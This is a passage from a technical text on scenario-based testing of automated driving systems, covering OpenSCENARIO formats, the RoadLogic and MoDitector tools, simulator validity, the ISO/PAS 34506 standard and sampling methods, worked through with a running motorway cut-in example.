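A simulated cut-in needs a road and traffic, which are usually described in separate files. The most common formats come from ASAM, an association that sets standards for automotive software tools. An OpenDRIVE file describes the fixed surroundings, such as lanes, curves and signs, and an OpenSCENARIO file describes whatever changes during the run. For example, a traffic light's position belongs in the OpenDRIVE file and its switching times in the OpenSCENARIO file (Tenbrock, König et al., 2021, *The ConScenD Dataset*).

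OpenSCENARIO comes in two versions that have little in common except the name. In the XML version, the author writes a fixed sequence of actions, each with a trigger. The simulator places the vehicles, checks continuously whether a trigger condition is true, and then starts the action. *BA-TRACE* (2026), a method for evaluating vehicle software, uses this version instead of random traffic, because random traffic cannot reproduce a dangerous moment with the same timing again and again. In pseudocode, the concrete cut-in might look like this, where "ego" is the usual name for the vehicle under test:

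```
road:   straight two-lane motorway  (in the OpenDRIVE file)
start:  ego in the left lane at 30 m/s
        other car in the right lane at 20 m/s, 83 m ahead
when the gap has shrunk to 33 m:
        other car moves one lane to the left, taking 4 s
```

The two distances follow from the 20-metre gap the scenario requires at the lane marking. If the other car is 1.8 metres wide, starts in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane and follows a smooth S-shaped path, it reaches the marking 1.3 seconds after it starts to move over. The gap shrinks by 13 metres in that time, so the trigger has to be at 33 metres. A further 50 metres give the ADS five seconds to start up, the same time Tenbrock and colleagues allowed. They wrote one template by hand for each logical scenario, with the parameters at the top, and used software to fill in the values.

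The second version, OpenSCENARIO DSL (domain-specific language), is declarative. The author states conditions that the run must meet and leaves open how the vehicles meet them:

```
ego:        drives at 22 to 36 m/s
            starts in the left lane
other car:  starts in the right lane, ahead of ego, up to 15 m/s slower
            ends in the same lane as ego, 5 to 60 m ahead
```

These few lines cover every cut-in in the logical scenario, but a simulator cannot run them until another program has worked out when each car moves. According to *Compiling OpenSCENARIO 2.1 for Scenario-Based Testing in CARLA* (Gamage and Gamage, 2026), a scenario takes about 150 to 300 lines in XML and 20 to 50 in the DSL, but far more tools support XML.

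XML is also hard for people to write and check by hand. Engineers tend to draw a road from above with arrows instead, but Schütt, Braun and colleagues (2021) point out in *SCEML* that such drawings don't show who moves first or under what conditions. They proposed a graphical language in which experts draw the sequence of manoeuvres and conditions as a graph, which software then converts to OpenSCENARIO.

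### One file, two different cut-ins

Neurohr and colleagues want evidence that scenario descriptions are expressive and unambiguous. A description is expressive enough if its author can state everything that matters, and unambiguous if every tool produces the same situation from it.

Tenbrock and colleagues extracted cut-ins and braking manoeuvres from drone recordings of German motorways and wrote them as OpenSCENARIO XML files for two open-source simulators, esmini and CARLA. The files give the other car's lane relative to the ego vehicle as +1 or −1, and the two simulators interpreted the sign in opposite ways. With the ego vehicle in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway, the same file would produce a cut-in from the right in one simulator and from the left in the other, and both runs would finish without an error message. The researchers had to produce a separate set of files for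 each simulator.

The version of CARLA used also did not support the S-shaped lane change, so a steady sideways movement replaced it. This makes the test easier, because the car in the example reaches the lane marking after 1.0 seconds instead of 1.3, when the gap is more than 23 metres instead of 20.

OpenSCENARIO also limited how closely the researchers could match real driving, because they could not use it to describe adequately how some drivers in the recordings braked in steps. Their simulated cut-ins differed from the recorded ones by an average of 0.40 metres in sideways position and tended to be slightly less aggressive. A car moving sideways at 1 m/s takes 0.4 seconds to cover 0.40 metres, and in that time a gap closing at 10 m/s shrinks by 4 metres.

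These findings date from 2021, and later versions of the tools may have fixed these faults. But a standard alone cannot prevent such faults, because each tool maker has to interpret it. A team that uses two simulators should run a few simple scenarios in both and compare the positions of the cars.

The connection between the scenario and the test case is also ambiguous. If a team keeps pass/fail criteria out of the scenario, as advised earlier, the two have to exchange signals, for example to start measurement when the other car crosses the marking. According to ASAM's *A Blueprint for New ADAS/AD Test Strategies*, this connection is still partly specific to each tool, so a team cannot transfer it to another tool.

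### RoadLogic: from a declaration to concrete runs

Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*, present what they believe is the first open-source program that turns OpenSCENARIO DSL into simulated runs and checks the result. Commercial tools for the language already existed. RoadLogic works in four steps:

1. **Translation.** The program converts the description into a symbolic automaton, which is a set of states with a condition on each move from one state to the next. For the cut-in, one condition would be that the other car is in the ego vehicle's lane and 5 to 60 metres ahead.
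2. **Planning.** It divides the road into cells one metre long and one lane wide, and time into steps of, for example, one second. A logic solver then looks for a sequence of speed and lane changes that meets all the conditions in order. Built-in rules forbid collisions, stopping and lane changes in immediate succession. If no plan of a given length works, the solver adds a time step and tries again.
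3. **Driving.** The plan is too coarse for a real car, which cannot jump from cell to cell. RoadLogic therefore gives each car a series of waypoints, and a motion planner called FrenetiX drives the cars through them in simulation, along paths that are physically possible.
4. **Checking.** A monitor compares the recorded run with the automaton from the first step. If the run does not match, the program rejects it and makes a new plan.

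The fourth step is needed because the third can break the plan, for example when a car takes longer to change lanes than the solver assumed.

Bartocci and colleagues tested RoadLogic on seven descriptions, including car-following, a lane change and several kinds of overtaking. They first generated ten runs from each, and all 70 matched their descriptions. Most took a few minutes. However, the runs for each description were very similar, because the solver usually makes a new plan by changing the last step of the previous one. They then randomized parameters such as the starting distance and generated 50 runs from each description. These runs varied much more, but some didn't match their description and others timed out. Timeouts were most common for an overtaking scenario in which the slower car had to keep its lane.

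One run also matched the description of overtaking without being the intended maneuver. The description required the faster car to start behind the slower one in the same lane, be to its left at some point, and finish ahead of it in the same lane. In this run, the faster car moved left, and the slower car then moved left behind it. The cut-in sketch has the same weakness, since the ego vehicle could meet its conditions by moving into the right lane behind the other car. Changing the last condition to "ends in the left lane, 5 to 60 m ahead of ego" would rule this out. A person still has to check that the description is right, because a monitor only checks whether a run matches it.

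In these experiments, RoadLogic planned the movements of all the cars. A real ADS would make its own decisions instead of following the waypoints, so the perfect score in the first experiment is weak evidence of how often the intended situation would arise in an actual test.

### Language models that write scenario files

A large language model can write a scenario file from a sentence such as "a slower car cuts in". *A Survey on the Application of Large Language Models in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways of doing this. In template filling, the model only supplies values for a prepared file. In end-to-end generation, it writes the whole file. Hybrid methods combine the two, often with a library of working code the model can use.

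The survey reports several typical errors. Meta's LLaMA produced invalid OpenSCENARIO syntax. GPT-4 lacked current information about the rules of SUMO, a traffic simulator, and produced different configurations from the same prompt. Other models wrote code that would not run. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, a review of 91 studies by Song, Ye and colleagues (2025), adds that models often do worse on situations that are rare in their training data. This is a serious drawback because developers most need help with rare situations.

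Most of the models in these surveys are from the GPT-4 generation or earlier, and current ones write code far more reliably. Researchers also handled several of the errors easily by sending the simulator's error messages back to the model until the file ran. Variation between answers does not matter once a team stores and reuses a file.

Error messages do not help when a file runs but contains the wrong situation, such as a cut-in from the wrong side. Zhao and colleagues describe one group that used a second language model to compare the output with the request. A monitor like RoadLogic's would be more dependable, provided that the first model does not write the conditions. Template filling avoids most of the problem, because a person has already checked the sequence of events and the model can only get the numbers wrong. For a simple cut-in, though, ordinary software can pick the numbers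 just as well. Language models are more useful for turning a crash report or an unusual request into a first draft.

### Testing as the software matures

Once the scenario files are ready, developers can test the ADS long before a vehicle is available. In an approach called X-in-the-loop, they connect the parts that exist so far to a simulated environment that reacts to them, and replace simulated parts with real ones as the project advances.

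| In the loop | What is real | What is simulated | What a cut-in test can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Nothing yet; a design model stands in for the software | Everything | Faulty logic, such as braking only after the other car has finished changing lane |
| Software | The program code, on an ordinary computer | Sensors, car and traffic | Coding errors and mismatches between modules |
| Hardware | The vehicle's own computer, sometimes with real sensors or brakes | The remaining parts of the car, and traffic | Delays, overload and lost messages |
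| Vehicle | The whole car, on a track or test rig | Other traffic | How the car actually brakes and how this affects its sensors |

Early tests are cheap, and faults are easier to trace because fewer parts are involved. ASAM describes an example of a software-in-the-loop test for a system that keeps a car in its lane at up to 60 km/h. The software runs on a simulated control unit, and the driver, car and surroundings are models. Testers vary parameters such as the curvature of the road and check each run against criteria such as a time to collision that never falls below one second. This criterion is stricter than requiring no collisions. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the reference driver would need a gap of about 18.8 metres to meet it, three metres more than to avoid a collision.

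Later tests find faults that earlier ones cannot. For example, an ADS might react in 0.65 seconds on a developer's powerful computer but take 0.85 seconds on the slower one in the car. At 10 m/s, this increases the distance it needs from 14.8 to 16.8 metres, which is more than the reference driver needs. Tests reveal this fault only when the software runs on the car's hardware. The verification stage then checks whether the results hold on the road.

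### Testing single modules

In the design stage, the developer gave each module its own criterion, such as recognizing the cut-in within 0.2 seconds. The developer can now test the modules against these criteria, but also needs to know which module errors are dangerous. *MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied this in the CARLA simulator using Pylot, an open-source ADS with separate perception, prediction, planning and control modules.

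The researchers first took 100 scenarios in which Pylot drove normally and added random errors to the output of one module at a time. When they shifted the predicted paths of other road users by up to 0.1 metres, 1% of runs failed. The failure rate rose to 17% for shifts of up to 0.5 metres and 45% for shifts of up to one metre. Distorting the detected outlines of objects by up to 50% caused only 19% of runs to fail. Most module errors caused no failure, because the error was irrelevant or another module compensated, so a list of failed module tests does not show which faults to fix first.

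MoDitector looks for collisions that a chosen module causes on its own. To do this, it needs a separate measure of error for each module:

- For perception, it compares the detected objects with their true positions in the simulator.
- For prediction, it compares the predicted paths with the true ones, after shifting the true paths by the perception error. Otherwise prediction would get the blame for perception's mistakes.
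- For planning, it checks whether the planned path runs into the predicted path of another object.
- For control, it compares the car's actual position and speed with the plan.

The program then generates scenarios and scores each one. The score is higher if the car came close to a collision and if the chosen module made larger errors than the other modules. The program modifies the high-scoring scenarios slightly and the low-scoring ones heavily, and runs them again. A collision counts only if the chosen module was the only one to exceed its error limit in the last half second.

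In four driving situations, MoDitector found an average of 216.7 such collisions, compared with 79.0 for the best of three other methods given the same time. Prediction caused 75.3 of them, planning 71.7, perception 55.3 and control 14.3. In one collision, a car to the right cut in, but the prediction module had predicted that it would stay in its lane, and Pylot kept going and hit it.

Wang and colleagues checked the attributions by rerunning each collision with the blamed module's output corrected. About 89% of the collisions attributed to perception and prediction disappeared, which is good evidence that those modules were responsible. All of those attributed to planning and control also disappeared, but this is much weaker evidence because the "correct" output was to brake at once, which might have prevented the collision whatever its cause.

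The method also ignores collisions that several modules contributed to, and these may be the majority. In a preliminary experiment with two existing search methods, about two-thirds of the 363 collisions could not be attributed to one module. The Tempe crash would also be hard to attribute to one module, since unstable classification led to poor prediction. The method does not work for end-to-end networks either.

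### Comparing two versions

Developers change the software daily during implementation, and each change can break something that worked before. In a regression test, they run the same scenarios on the old and new versions and look for differences.

Comparing only passes and failures misses gradual decline. Suppose the old version reacts to the cut-in in 0.75 seconds and the new one in 0.95. With a gap of 20 metres, both avoid the collision, the old version with 4.2 metres to spare and the new one with 2.2. If the tests use widely spaced gap values, both versions may get the same verdict at every gap. Recording the remaining distance as well as the verdict reveals the change.

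The team can replay recorded sensor data to both versions of a perception module, which is quick and gives both the same input. Replay does not work for the whole vehicle, because if the new version brakes earlier than the car that made the recording, the recorded images no longer show what its camera would see.

### When the other cars do not react

The same difficulty affects the other cars in a simulation. Suppose the scenario file sets the other car to start changing lane after five seconds because its writer assumed that the ego vehicle would drive at 30 m/s. If the ADS chooses 28 m/s, the gap when the other car reaches the lane marking is about 32 metres instead of 20, and the closing speed is only 8 m/s, so the ADS passes a much easier test than the writer intended.

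A trigger that depends on the distance between the cars solves part of the problem. The other car waits until the gap is 33 metres and crosses the marking about 22 metres ahead. To also restore the closing speed, the scenario's author can define the other car's speed relative to the ego vehicle. The simulator then has to keep recalculating that speed, as it does in Gamage and Gamage's software for running DSL files in CARLA.

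Even so, the cut-in may never happen. A cautious ADS might see the slow car in the next lane and slow to the same speed, as Waymo's vehicle often did in its track tests. The gap then never shrinks to 33 metres, so the other car stays in its lane. The test software should report that the cut-in did not take place, because a report of no collision doesn't by itself show whether the ADS was cautious or the scenario file was badly written.

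Making the other cars more responsive can make a test less realistic. A car that constantly adjusts its speed to force a cut-in at exactly 20 metres acts adversarially, and a failure against it reveals little about ordinary traffic. Cars behind the ego vehicle also need to react, because a car that follows a fixed path will drive into the ego vehicle when it brakes. These cars need a driver model, and Schütt and colleagues note that two such models can lead to different outcomes from the same parameter values.

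### When identical runs give different results

A developer who runs the same file twice with the same software may get two different results. The simulator and the ADS are usually separate programs, and the time they take to exchange messages varies with how busy the computer is. A delay of 0.05 seconds shifts the cut-in by half a metre at 10 m/s. At a gap of 16 metres, where the reference driver has only 0.2 metres to spare, that shift can determine whether the vehicles collide. The software that runs the scenario can add to the variation. *OSC2Runner* (2026), another program for running DSL files in CARLA, is partly a response to older tools that let simultaneous actions fall out of sync.

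Wang and colleagues ran each experiment three times in CARLA's synchronous mode, in which the simulator waits for the ADS before calculating the next time step. Synchronous mode makes the results more consistent, but it also hides delays in the software, because the simulated traffic stands still while the ADS is computing. A team therefore also needs to test in real time and accept some variation in the results.

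Repeating a scenario reliably reveals intermittent failures only if it is run enough times. If an ADS fails a cut-in 5% of the time, three runs will all pass in 86% of cases, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Regression tests also need many runs. If the old version fails 2 runs in 100 and the new one fails 4, the difference could easily be chance. The problem is worse in real vehicles because testers cannot recreate the exact conditions. A tester interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) described critical failures that appear only occasionally and take several teams to track down.

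### When the installed network differs from the tested one

Developers train neural networks on large computers, but the car's computer has less memory and computing power, so they compress the network before installing it. They can store its numbers with fewer digits (quantization), remove connections that contribute little (pruning), or train a smaller network to imitate the large one (distillation). Each method can change the output slightly, and an engineer in the same interview study said networks may behave differently after conversion.

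A slight change matters when the output is close to a threshold. Suppose the software accepts a detection once the network's confidence exceeds 0.50. For a car partly obscured by low sun, the original network might give 0.51 and the compressed one 0.49. If the confidence takes another 0.2 seconds to pass the threshold, the ADS loses two metres of a 20-metre gap. Average accuracy on a large set of images might hardly change, because few images are so close to the threshold.

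The team can treat the original and compressed networks as two versions of the software and run regression tests on both, with extra scenarios in poor visibility. It should also compress the network early, because otherwise most of the results from this stage will come from a network that won't be used in any car.

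## Verification stage: test environments and whether their results can be trusted

In the verification stage, testers check the finished ADS against its requirements, using the scenario files and acceptance criteria from the earlier stages. They do most of this in simulation, so they need to know whether a simulated result would also hold on the road. Neurohr and colleagues want the evidence for this to cover the simulation, its models and the interactions between them.

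*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. It describes two ways these differences can make test results misleading. If the simulator is easier than reality, the ADS passes tests that the real car would fail, which gives false confidence. If the simulator is harder, it produces false alarms, and engineers spend time on faults the real car does not have.

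### How 0.2 seconds can change a verdict

Suppose the real ADS starts braking 0.9 seconds after the other car crosses the lane marking, but the simulated sensors deliver their measurements 0.2 seconds too early. In simulation, the ADS therefore reacts in 0.7 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 2 metres in 0.2 seconds, so the error shifts the smallest avoidable gap by 2 metres:

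| | Reaction time | Gap needed at 10 m/s | Result with a 17-metre gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADS in simulation | 0.7 s | 15.3 m | Avoids the collision |
| Reference driver | 0.75 s | 15.8 m | Avoids the collision |
| ADS in the real car | 0.9 s | 17.3 m | Hits the other car at 2 m/s |

The ADS does better than the reference driver in simulation but worse in reality. If the simulated sensors were 0.2 seconds too slow instead of too fast, a good ADS could fail the same test.

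With a gap of 20 metres, the ADS can take up to about 1.17 seconds to react and still avoid the collision, so it passes both in simulation and in reality despite the error. With a gap of 16 metres, it has only 0.77 seconds, so the same error can change the result. Testers therefore cannot say whether a sensor model is accurate enough until they know which test they will use it for.

### Checking the models of sensors, vehicles and traffic

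**Sensor models** calculate what a camera, radar or lidar would measure. Engineers can check them by placing a real sensor and a target at known positions and comparing the measurements with the model's output. For a lidar, they might compare the strength of the reflections and the number of points lost in rain. Some laboratories have chambers that produce artificial rain, fog or spray for this purpose.

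Another check is to give real and simulated images to the same detection software and compare what it detects. This is more relevant to safety, since many differences between images have no effect on the ADS. However, the result applies only to that software. The team has to repeat the check after retraining a network, because the new version may respond to a detail that the old one ignored. Lambertenghi and colleagues counted only 10 studies of radar perception, compared with 56 of camera perception, although many systems rely on radar to measure the distance and speed of a car that cuts in.

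**Vehicle dynamics models** calculate how the car moves when the ADS brakes or steers. They are the easiest to check, because engineers can record a real car's commands and movements, give the same commands to the model, and compare the accelerations. *A Taxonomy for Quality in Simulation-based Development and Testing* (Schütt, Steimle and colleagues, 2021) describes a statistical method that checks a model separately from its parameter values. This helps engineers find the cause of an error, because the equations may be right while the tyre values belong to a different car. Other researchers have adapted the method for sensor models.

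**Traffic models** are harder to check because there is no single correct answer. If the automated vehicle brakes for a cut-in, one driver behind it may brake at once and another may change lane. Engineers therefore compare distributions, such as the speeds and spacing in recorded and simulated traffic. A model can match the recordings on average and still get rare behaviour wrong. For example, it might reproduce the average gap at a cut-in but never produce a gap of less than 10 metres. The drivers in the recordings were also reacting mostly to other people, and may behave differently around an ADS that always leaves a long gap.

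### When accurate models give inaccurate results together

Suppose the sensor model is 0.1 seconds too fast, the simulator leaves out a 0.05-second delay in passing on the data, and the simulated brakes respond 0.05 seconds too early. A team that tolerates errors of up to 0.1 seconds would accept all three, but together they total 0.2 seconds and shift the avoidable gap by 2 metres. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026) warns about this kind of accumulation. It compared five frameworks and regulations for assessing simulations and found that none had a systematic way to deal with it.

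They suggest measuring how strongly each model affects the final result. In the cut-in, the formula for the avoidable gap shows that if the real car brakes at 5.5 m/s² instead of the simulated 6 m/s², it needs about 0.8 metres more at a closing speed of 10 m/s, almost as much as a delay of 0.1 seconds would add. On a wet road, where the car might brake at 3.5 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², the same 0.5 m/s² error adds 1.8 metres. A team that studied only dry roads would therefore underestimate the importance of the brake model. For this reason, Barbedienne and colleagues say that the analysis must use the same scenarios and parameter ranges as the decision it supports. Most established techniques measure the influence of single parameters, and it is not obvious how to derive the influence of a whole model from that.

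### A simulator can be valid for one claim and useless for another

Euro NCAP's (2025) virtual testing protocol defines "perfect perception" as the assumption that every object within the sensors' idealised field of view exists with 100% probability and appears once the physical sensors would have classified it. Such a simulation can show whether the planning software brakes early and hard enough when another car cuts in, but not whether low sun would prevent the sensors from detecting that car, because the simulation assumes detection.

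Validity also depends on the decision the results will support. If the simulated sensors are 0.2 seconds too fast, the old and new versions of the software both need a gap 2 metres longer in reality than in simulation. The simulator may still show correctly which version is better, but it cannot show whether either passes a test with a 17-metre gap.

Adding detail to every model does not solve the problem. Detailed models take longer to run, and Lambertenghi and colleagues note that existing studies have not shown that more detail always makes the conclusions more reliable. For example, a more detailed tyre model does not correct a sensor delay.

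### Assigning the cut-in to a test bench

Steimle, Weber and Maurer (2021), in *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results*, propose a method for deciding where to run each test case. The unit they assign is a test bench configuration, meaning a particular combination of models and hardware on a bench. One bench may offer several configurations, for example with a simple or a detailed vehicle model. The method has eight steps:

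1. Find the benches that can run the test object, such as the ADS software on its own computer.
2. Work out what the test case demands of each model, such as the hardest braking, and reject models that are not valid over that range.
3. Combine the remaining models and hardware into configurations, taking into account any errors that arise from connecting them.
4. Give each configuration a cost, such as a weighted sum of time and money.
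5. Choose the cheapest.
6. Run the test.
7. Check whether any model left the range in which it is valid. If none did, accept the result.
8. If one did, correct the demands from the second step and repeat the process from there.

The seventh step is necessary because testers can't be sure in advance what the ADS will do. Steimle and colleagues give an example in which a faster car cuts in front of the automated vehicle. To test the software on its real control unit, they rule out the software-in-the-loop bench. They expect gentle braking, so they choose a hardware-in-the-loop bench with a simple vehicle model, which is valid for braking up to 6 m/s² and sideways acceleration up to 3 m/s². But the ADS changes lane instead and reaches 3.5 m/s² sideways, so the testers have to discard the result and repeat the run with a detailed model, valid up to 8 m/s² in both directions. The numbers are invented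 for illustration, so the example doesn't show how well the method works in practice.

The cut-in by a slower car makes greater demands on the brakes. With a gap of 20 metres, an ADS that reacts in 0.75 seconds has to brake at 4 m/s² or more, which the simple model can handle. With a gap of 16 metres, it needs almost 6 m/s², and a cautious ADS may well brake harder than it needs to. Testers would do better to use the detailed model from the start for such short gaps. The complete set of cut-in tests might be divided like this:

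| Cut-ins | Where to run them | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dry road, clear view, several metres more than the reference driver needs | Simulation | Small errors do not change the verdict |
| Gap close to the reference driver's limit | Simulation, with a sample repeated on a track | Small errors in delay or braking can change the verdict |
| Gap too short to avoid a collision | Simulation, with a few track runs against a soft target | Impact speed depends on the brake model, and a real crash would be dangerous |
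| Low sun or spray | Track, with the real sensors | Evidence for the sensor models is weak |
| Ordinary cut-ins by other drivers | Public road | Drivers behave in ways that the traffic model may not include |

Vehicle-in-the-loop tests, in which a real car brakes for a virtual one, remove the risk of a crash, but how realistic the sensing is depends on how the virtual car is presented to the ADS. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compared four kinds of test on a small vehicle indoors and found that software-in-the-loop and vehicle-in-the-loop tests simplified critical aspects of movement and sensing. Mixed reality, which combines real surroundings with virtual content, made the sensing more realistic without reducing safety or control. It is uncertain whether this also holds for a full-size car at 30 m/s.

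Manufacturers usually test in simulation first, then on a closed track, then on public roads, according to *Mind the Gap!* (2021). Testers cannot stage a cut-in at 16 metres on a public road without endangering people, but road tests expose the vehicle to things nobody thought to simulate, such as an unusual reflection or a driver who changes their mind halfway through a manoeuvre. Testers can also measure the sensor delay during harmless cut-ins and compare it with the simulated delay.

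The method's main weakness is its second step, which requires testers to know the range in which each model is valid. Steimle and colleagues found accepted measures of this range for some models, such as those of vehicle dynamics, but not for most sensor models or for combinations of models. They write that an automated process would strictly have to reject every model without objective evidence of its range. That would exclude most simulations, so experts have to judge the range themselves where evidence is missing. The method is still useful because it requires experts to state which ranges they assumed and check after the run whether the assumptions held.

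### How well simulation predicts the track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, ran the same tests in simulation and on a track in California. In their scenario, an automated car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. They built a digital copy of the track and simulated 1,294 variants of the scenario. They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other, which happened in 2% of the runs.

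They then chose seven variants and ran them 23 times on the track, with a real car and a dummy on a moving platform:

| Result in simulation | Variants | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe | 5 | 15 | 1 |

The simulator was clearly useful for finding dangerous situations, but the results are imprecise because there were so few runs. Even if all eight runs of the unsafe variants were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of unsafe runs would be about 24% to 91%.

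One of the variants that were safe in simulation had an unsafe run on the track. If the shares of unsafe track runs were the same across all 1,294 simulated variants, about 100 would be unsafe on the track, including about 85 that the simulator had passed. The real number is probably lower, because Fremont and colleagues chose three of the five safe variants for being close to unsafe ones. Most simulated runs pass, so even a small share of wrong passes can outnumber all the failures that a simulator finds.

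Comparing verdicts does not show how far apart the movements were. The researchers therefore took four track runs with accurate position data, simulated each five times with the values measured on the track, and compared the car's paths. They measured both the largest and the average deviation. Both measures combine distance and time, so that being one metre or one second off counts as 1.

| | Track compared with simulation | Repeated simulations compared with each other |
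|---|---|---|
| Largest deviation | 5.1 to 10.9 | 1.1 to 3.7 |
| Average deviation | 0.9 to 1.4 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator modelled a slight uphill slope imprecisely. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulation alone was not accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car. In the cut-in, an average deviation of one metre would make simulated runs with a 16-metre gap inconclusive, because the reference driver has only 0.2 metres to spare.

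Some of the disagreement came from the track. The moving platform could not start automatically at a set distance or time, so someone had to start it by hand when a timer ran out. In the cut-in, starting the other car 0.2 seconds late would change the gap as much as the error in the simulated sensors. Track tests are also slow. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half a day to run it about 25 times. At that rate, 10,000 cut-ins would take 400 days.

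The experiment is old, and simulators have improved since, but few studies compare verdicts even now. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 107 compared sensor data or detection results, 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight reported pass/fail or disengagement rates. The theory is also at an early stage. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) give an example of formal reasoning about how well simulated and real results agree. They describe it as a first step towards statistically defensible safety claims.

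### A standard for virtual test environments

A developer also has to convince others, such as the approval authority, that the simulation is valid. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024) distinguishes validity from credibility, the quality that makes people believe the results. Nobody can produce credibility objectively, but evidence of validity supports it. Barbedienne and colleagues criticise existing frameworks because they rely largely on what model makers report about their own work. This is a particular problem when a supplier provides a model without the test data behind it.

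ISO published ISO/PAS 34506, a scheme for qualifying virtual test environments for automated driving systems, on 7 October 2026 (ISO, 2026). Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* lists three levels of qualification. The cut-in examples are illustrative.

| Level | Subject | Possible evidence for the cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | How the environment performs | Simulated and measured gaps agree in a set of track runs |
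| Process | How its makers developed it | Records show who changed the sensor delay, when and why |
| Usage | How testers use it | No run exceeds the braking range in which the vehicle model is valid |

The last two levels are useful because an accurate simulator can still give wrong results after a careless update or in an unsuitable test. The scheme covers open-loop tests, in which the ADS's decisions do not affect what it senses next, and closed-loop tests, in which they do. Manufacturers can use the scheme to support their evidence under the new UN rules, which require credible test environments, but it does not replace the rules' requirements.

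The scheme deals with the neglected problem of validating the complete simulation. According to ISO, it does not cover validating individual sensor or vehicle dynamics models, or evaluating the ADS itself, so developers still need separate evidence for each model. How far it addresses the criticism of self-reporting will depend on whether someone independent checks the measurements.

### Simulators learned from recorded drives

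In a conventional simulator, artists and engineers build the road and cars by hand, and the images often look artificial. Newer simulators learn from recordings. Some use neural rendering, which reconstructs a recorded scene in three dimensions and generates views of it from new positions. Others use a world model, a neural network that predicts what the sensors will record next, given what the vehicle does.

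These methods can reproduce worn lane markings, dirty cars and low sun without anyone having to model them. Unlike plain replay, they can also turn a recording into a closed-loop test, because the simulator generates the images the camera would have recorded if the car had driven differently. This could make simulation useful for perception tests that now need a track.

A realistic video can still get distances wrong. For example, a world model might generate a convincing video of a cut-in in which the other car's size corresponds to a distance of 22 metres instead of 20. The test would then be easier than the tester intended, and nobody would notice by watching. A conventional simulator records every object's position, so testers can check the gap. If a world model produces only video, testers have to estimate the gap from the images, which adds another source of error.

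Researchers often judge generated images by how closely they resemble real ones. Lambertenghi and colleagues found 18 studies that used statistical scores for this, but a good score does not show that the ADS would behave as it would in reality. A more direct check would be to stage a cut-in on a track, recreate it in the learned simulator, and compare when the ADS detects the other car and how hard the ADS brakes.

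Even that would support only claims about similar situations. A vehicle dynamics model can have a stated limit, such as 8 m/s², but it is hard to say where a learned model stops being reliable. Close cut-ins are rare in recordings, so the simulator may be least accurate in the tests that matter most. If the developer trained the ADS on the same recordings, the ADS and the simulator may share the same gaps, which the tests would not reveal.

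Wayve, a British automated driving company that contributed to ISO/PAS 34506, told Highways News that it hopes the standard will expand to cover the latest simulation methods.

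## Verification stage: choosing which concrete scenarios to run

A simulator can only run concrete scenarios, so testers have to pick values from the ranges in each logical scenario. The claims they can make from the results depend on how they picked those values.

| Method | Which values testers run | What the results support |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | Values at regular steps through each range | How the vehicle behaves at those points |
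| Boundary values | Values close to a known limit | Whether the vehicle meets the requirement where that is hardest |
| Random sampling | Values as often as they occur in real traffic | An estimate of the failure rate in that traffic |
| Importance sampling | Dangerous values more often than in traffic, with a correction | The same estimate, usually from fewer runs |
| Search | Values that earlier runs suggest are more dangerous | Proof that certain failures exist, but no failure rate |

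### Failures between the grid points

A grid can miss failures that lie between its points. Suppose an ADS reacts in 1.1 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, it needs a gap of 19.3 metres to avoid a collision. The reference driver needs only 15.8 metres, so the ADS violates the requirement at every gap between those two distances.

Tests at 10 and 20 metres don't reveal this unless the criterion also compares impact speeds. The ADS stops in time at 20 metres, and the collision at 10 metres counts as unavoidable because the reference driver would crash too.

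A grid with steps of 3.5 metres or less would include at least one failing gap. But testers don't know how wide the failing range is until they have found it, and a narrower range would need a finer grid.

Boundary values work better for this kind of fault. A single run at 16 metres exposes the slow reaction, because the ADS hits the other car at 6.3 m/s. The limit increases with the closing speed, from 5.8 metres at 5 m/s to 30 metres at 15 m/s, so testers need a series of runs along it. But the method only finds faults near a limit somebody has calculated, so it would miss an ADS that loses track of a car next to a guardrail 45 metres ahead.

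Neither method gives a failure rate, because real drivers may produce the failing values every day or almost never. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) expresses the crash rate mathematically as the volume of the dangerous part of the range, weighted by the probability of the scenarios in it.

### Sampling from real traffic

Testers can estimate a failure rate with the Monte Carlo method, drawing values at random from the probability distributions that the developer attached to the logical scenario. If the distributions are right, the share of runs that fail is an estimate of the share of real cut-ins in which the vehicle would fail.

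A good ADS fails so rarely that estimating its failure rate takes many runs. If it fails in one of every 100,000 cut-ins, testers need about 100 failures to estimate the rate to within roughly 10%, which means ten million runs. At one second per run, a thousand computers would finish in under three hours, but detailed simulations are much slower. In one recent experiment with truck software, described below, 2,000 runs took 26 hours. At that speed, ten million would take about 15 years on the same equipment.

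In importance sampling, testers deliberately run dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in traffic, then correct for having done so. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, use a formula that amounts to this:

**failure rate ≈ (1/*n*) · Σ *w*(*xᵢ*) · *F*(*xᵢ*), where *w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)**

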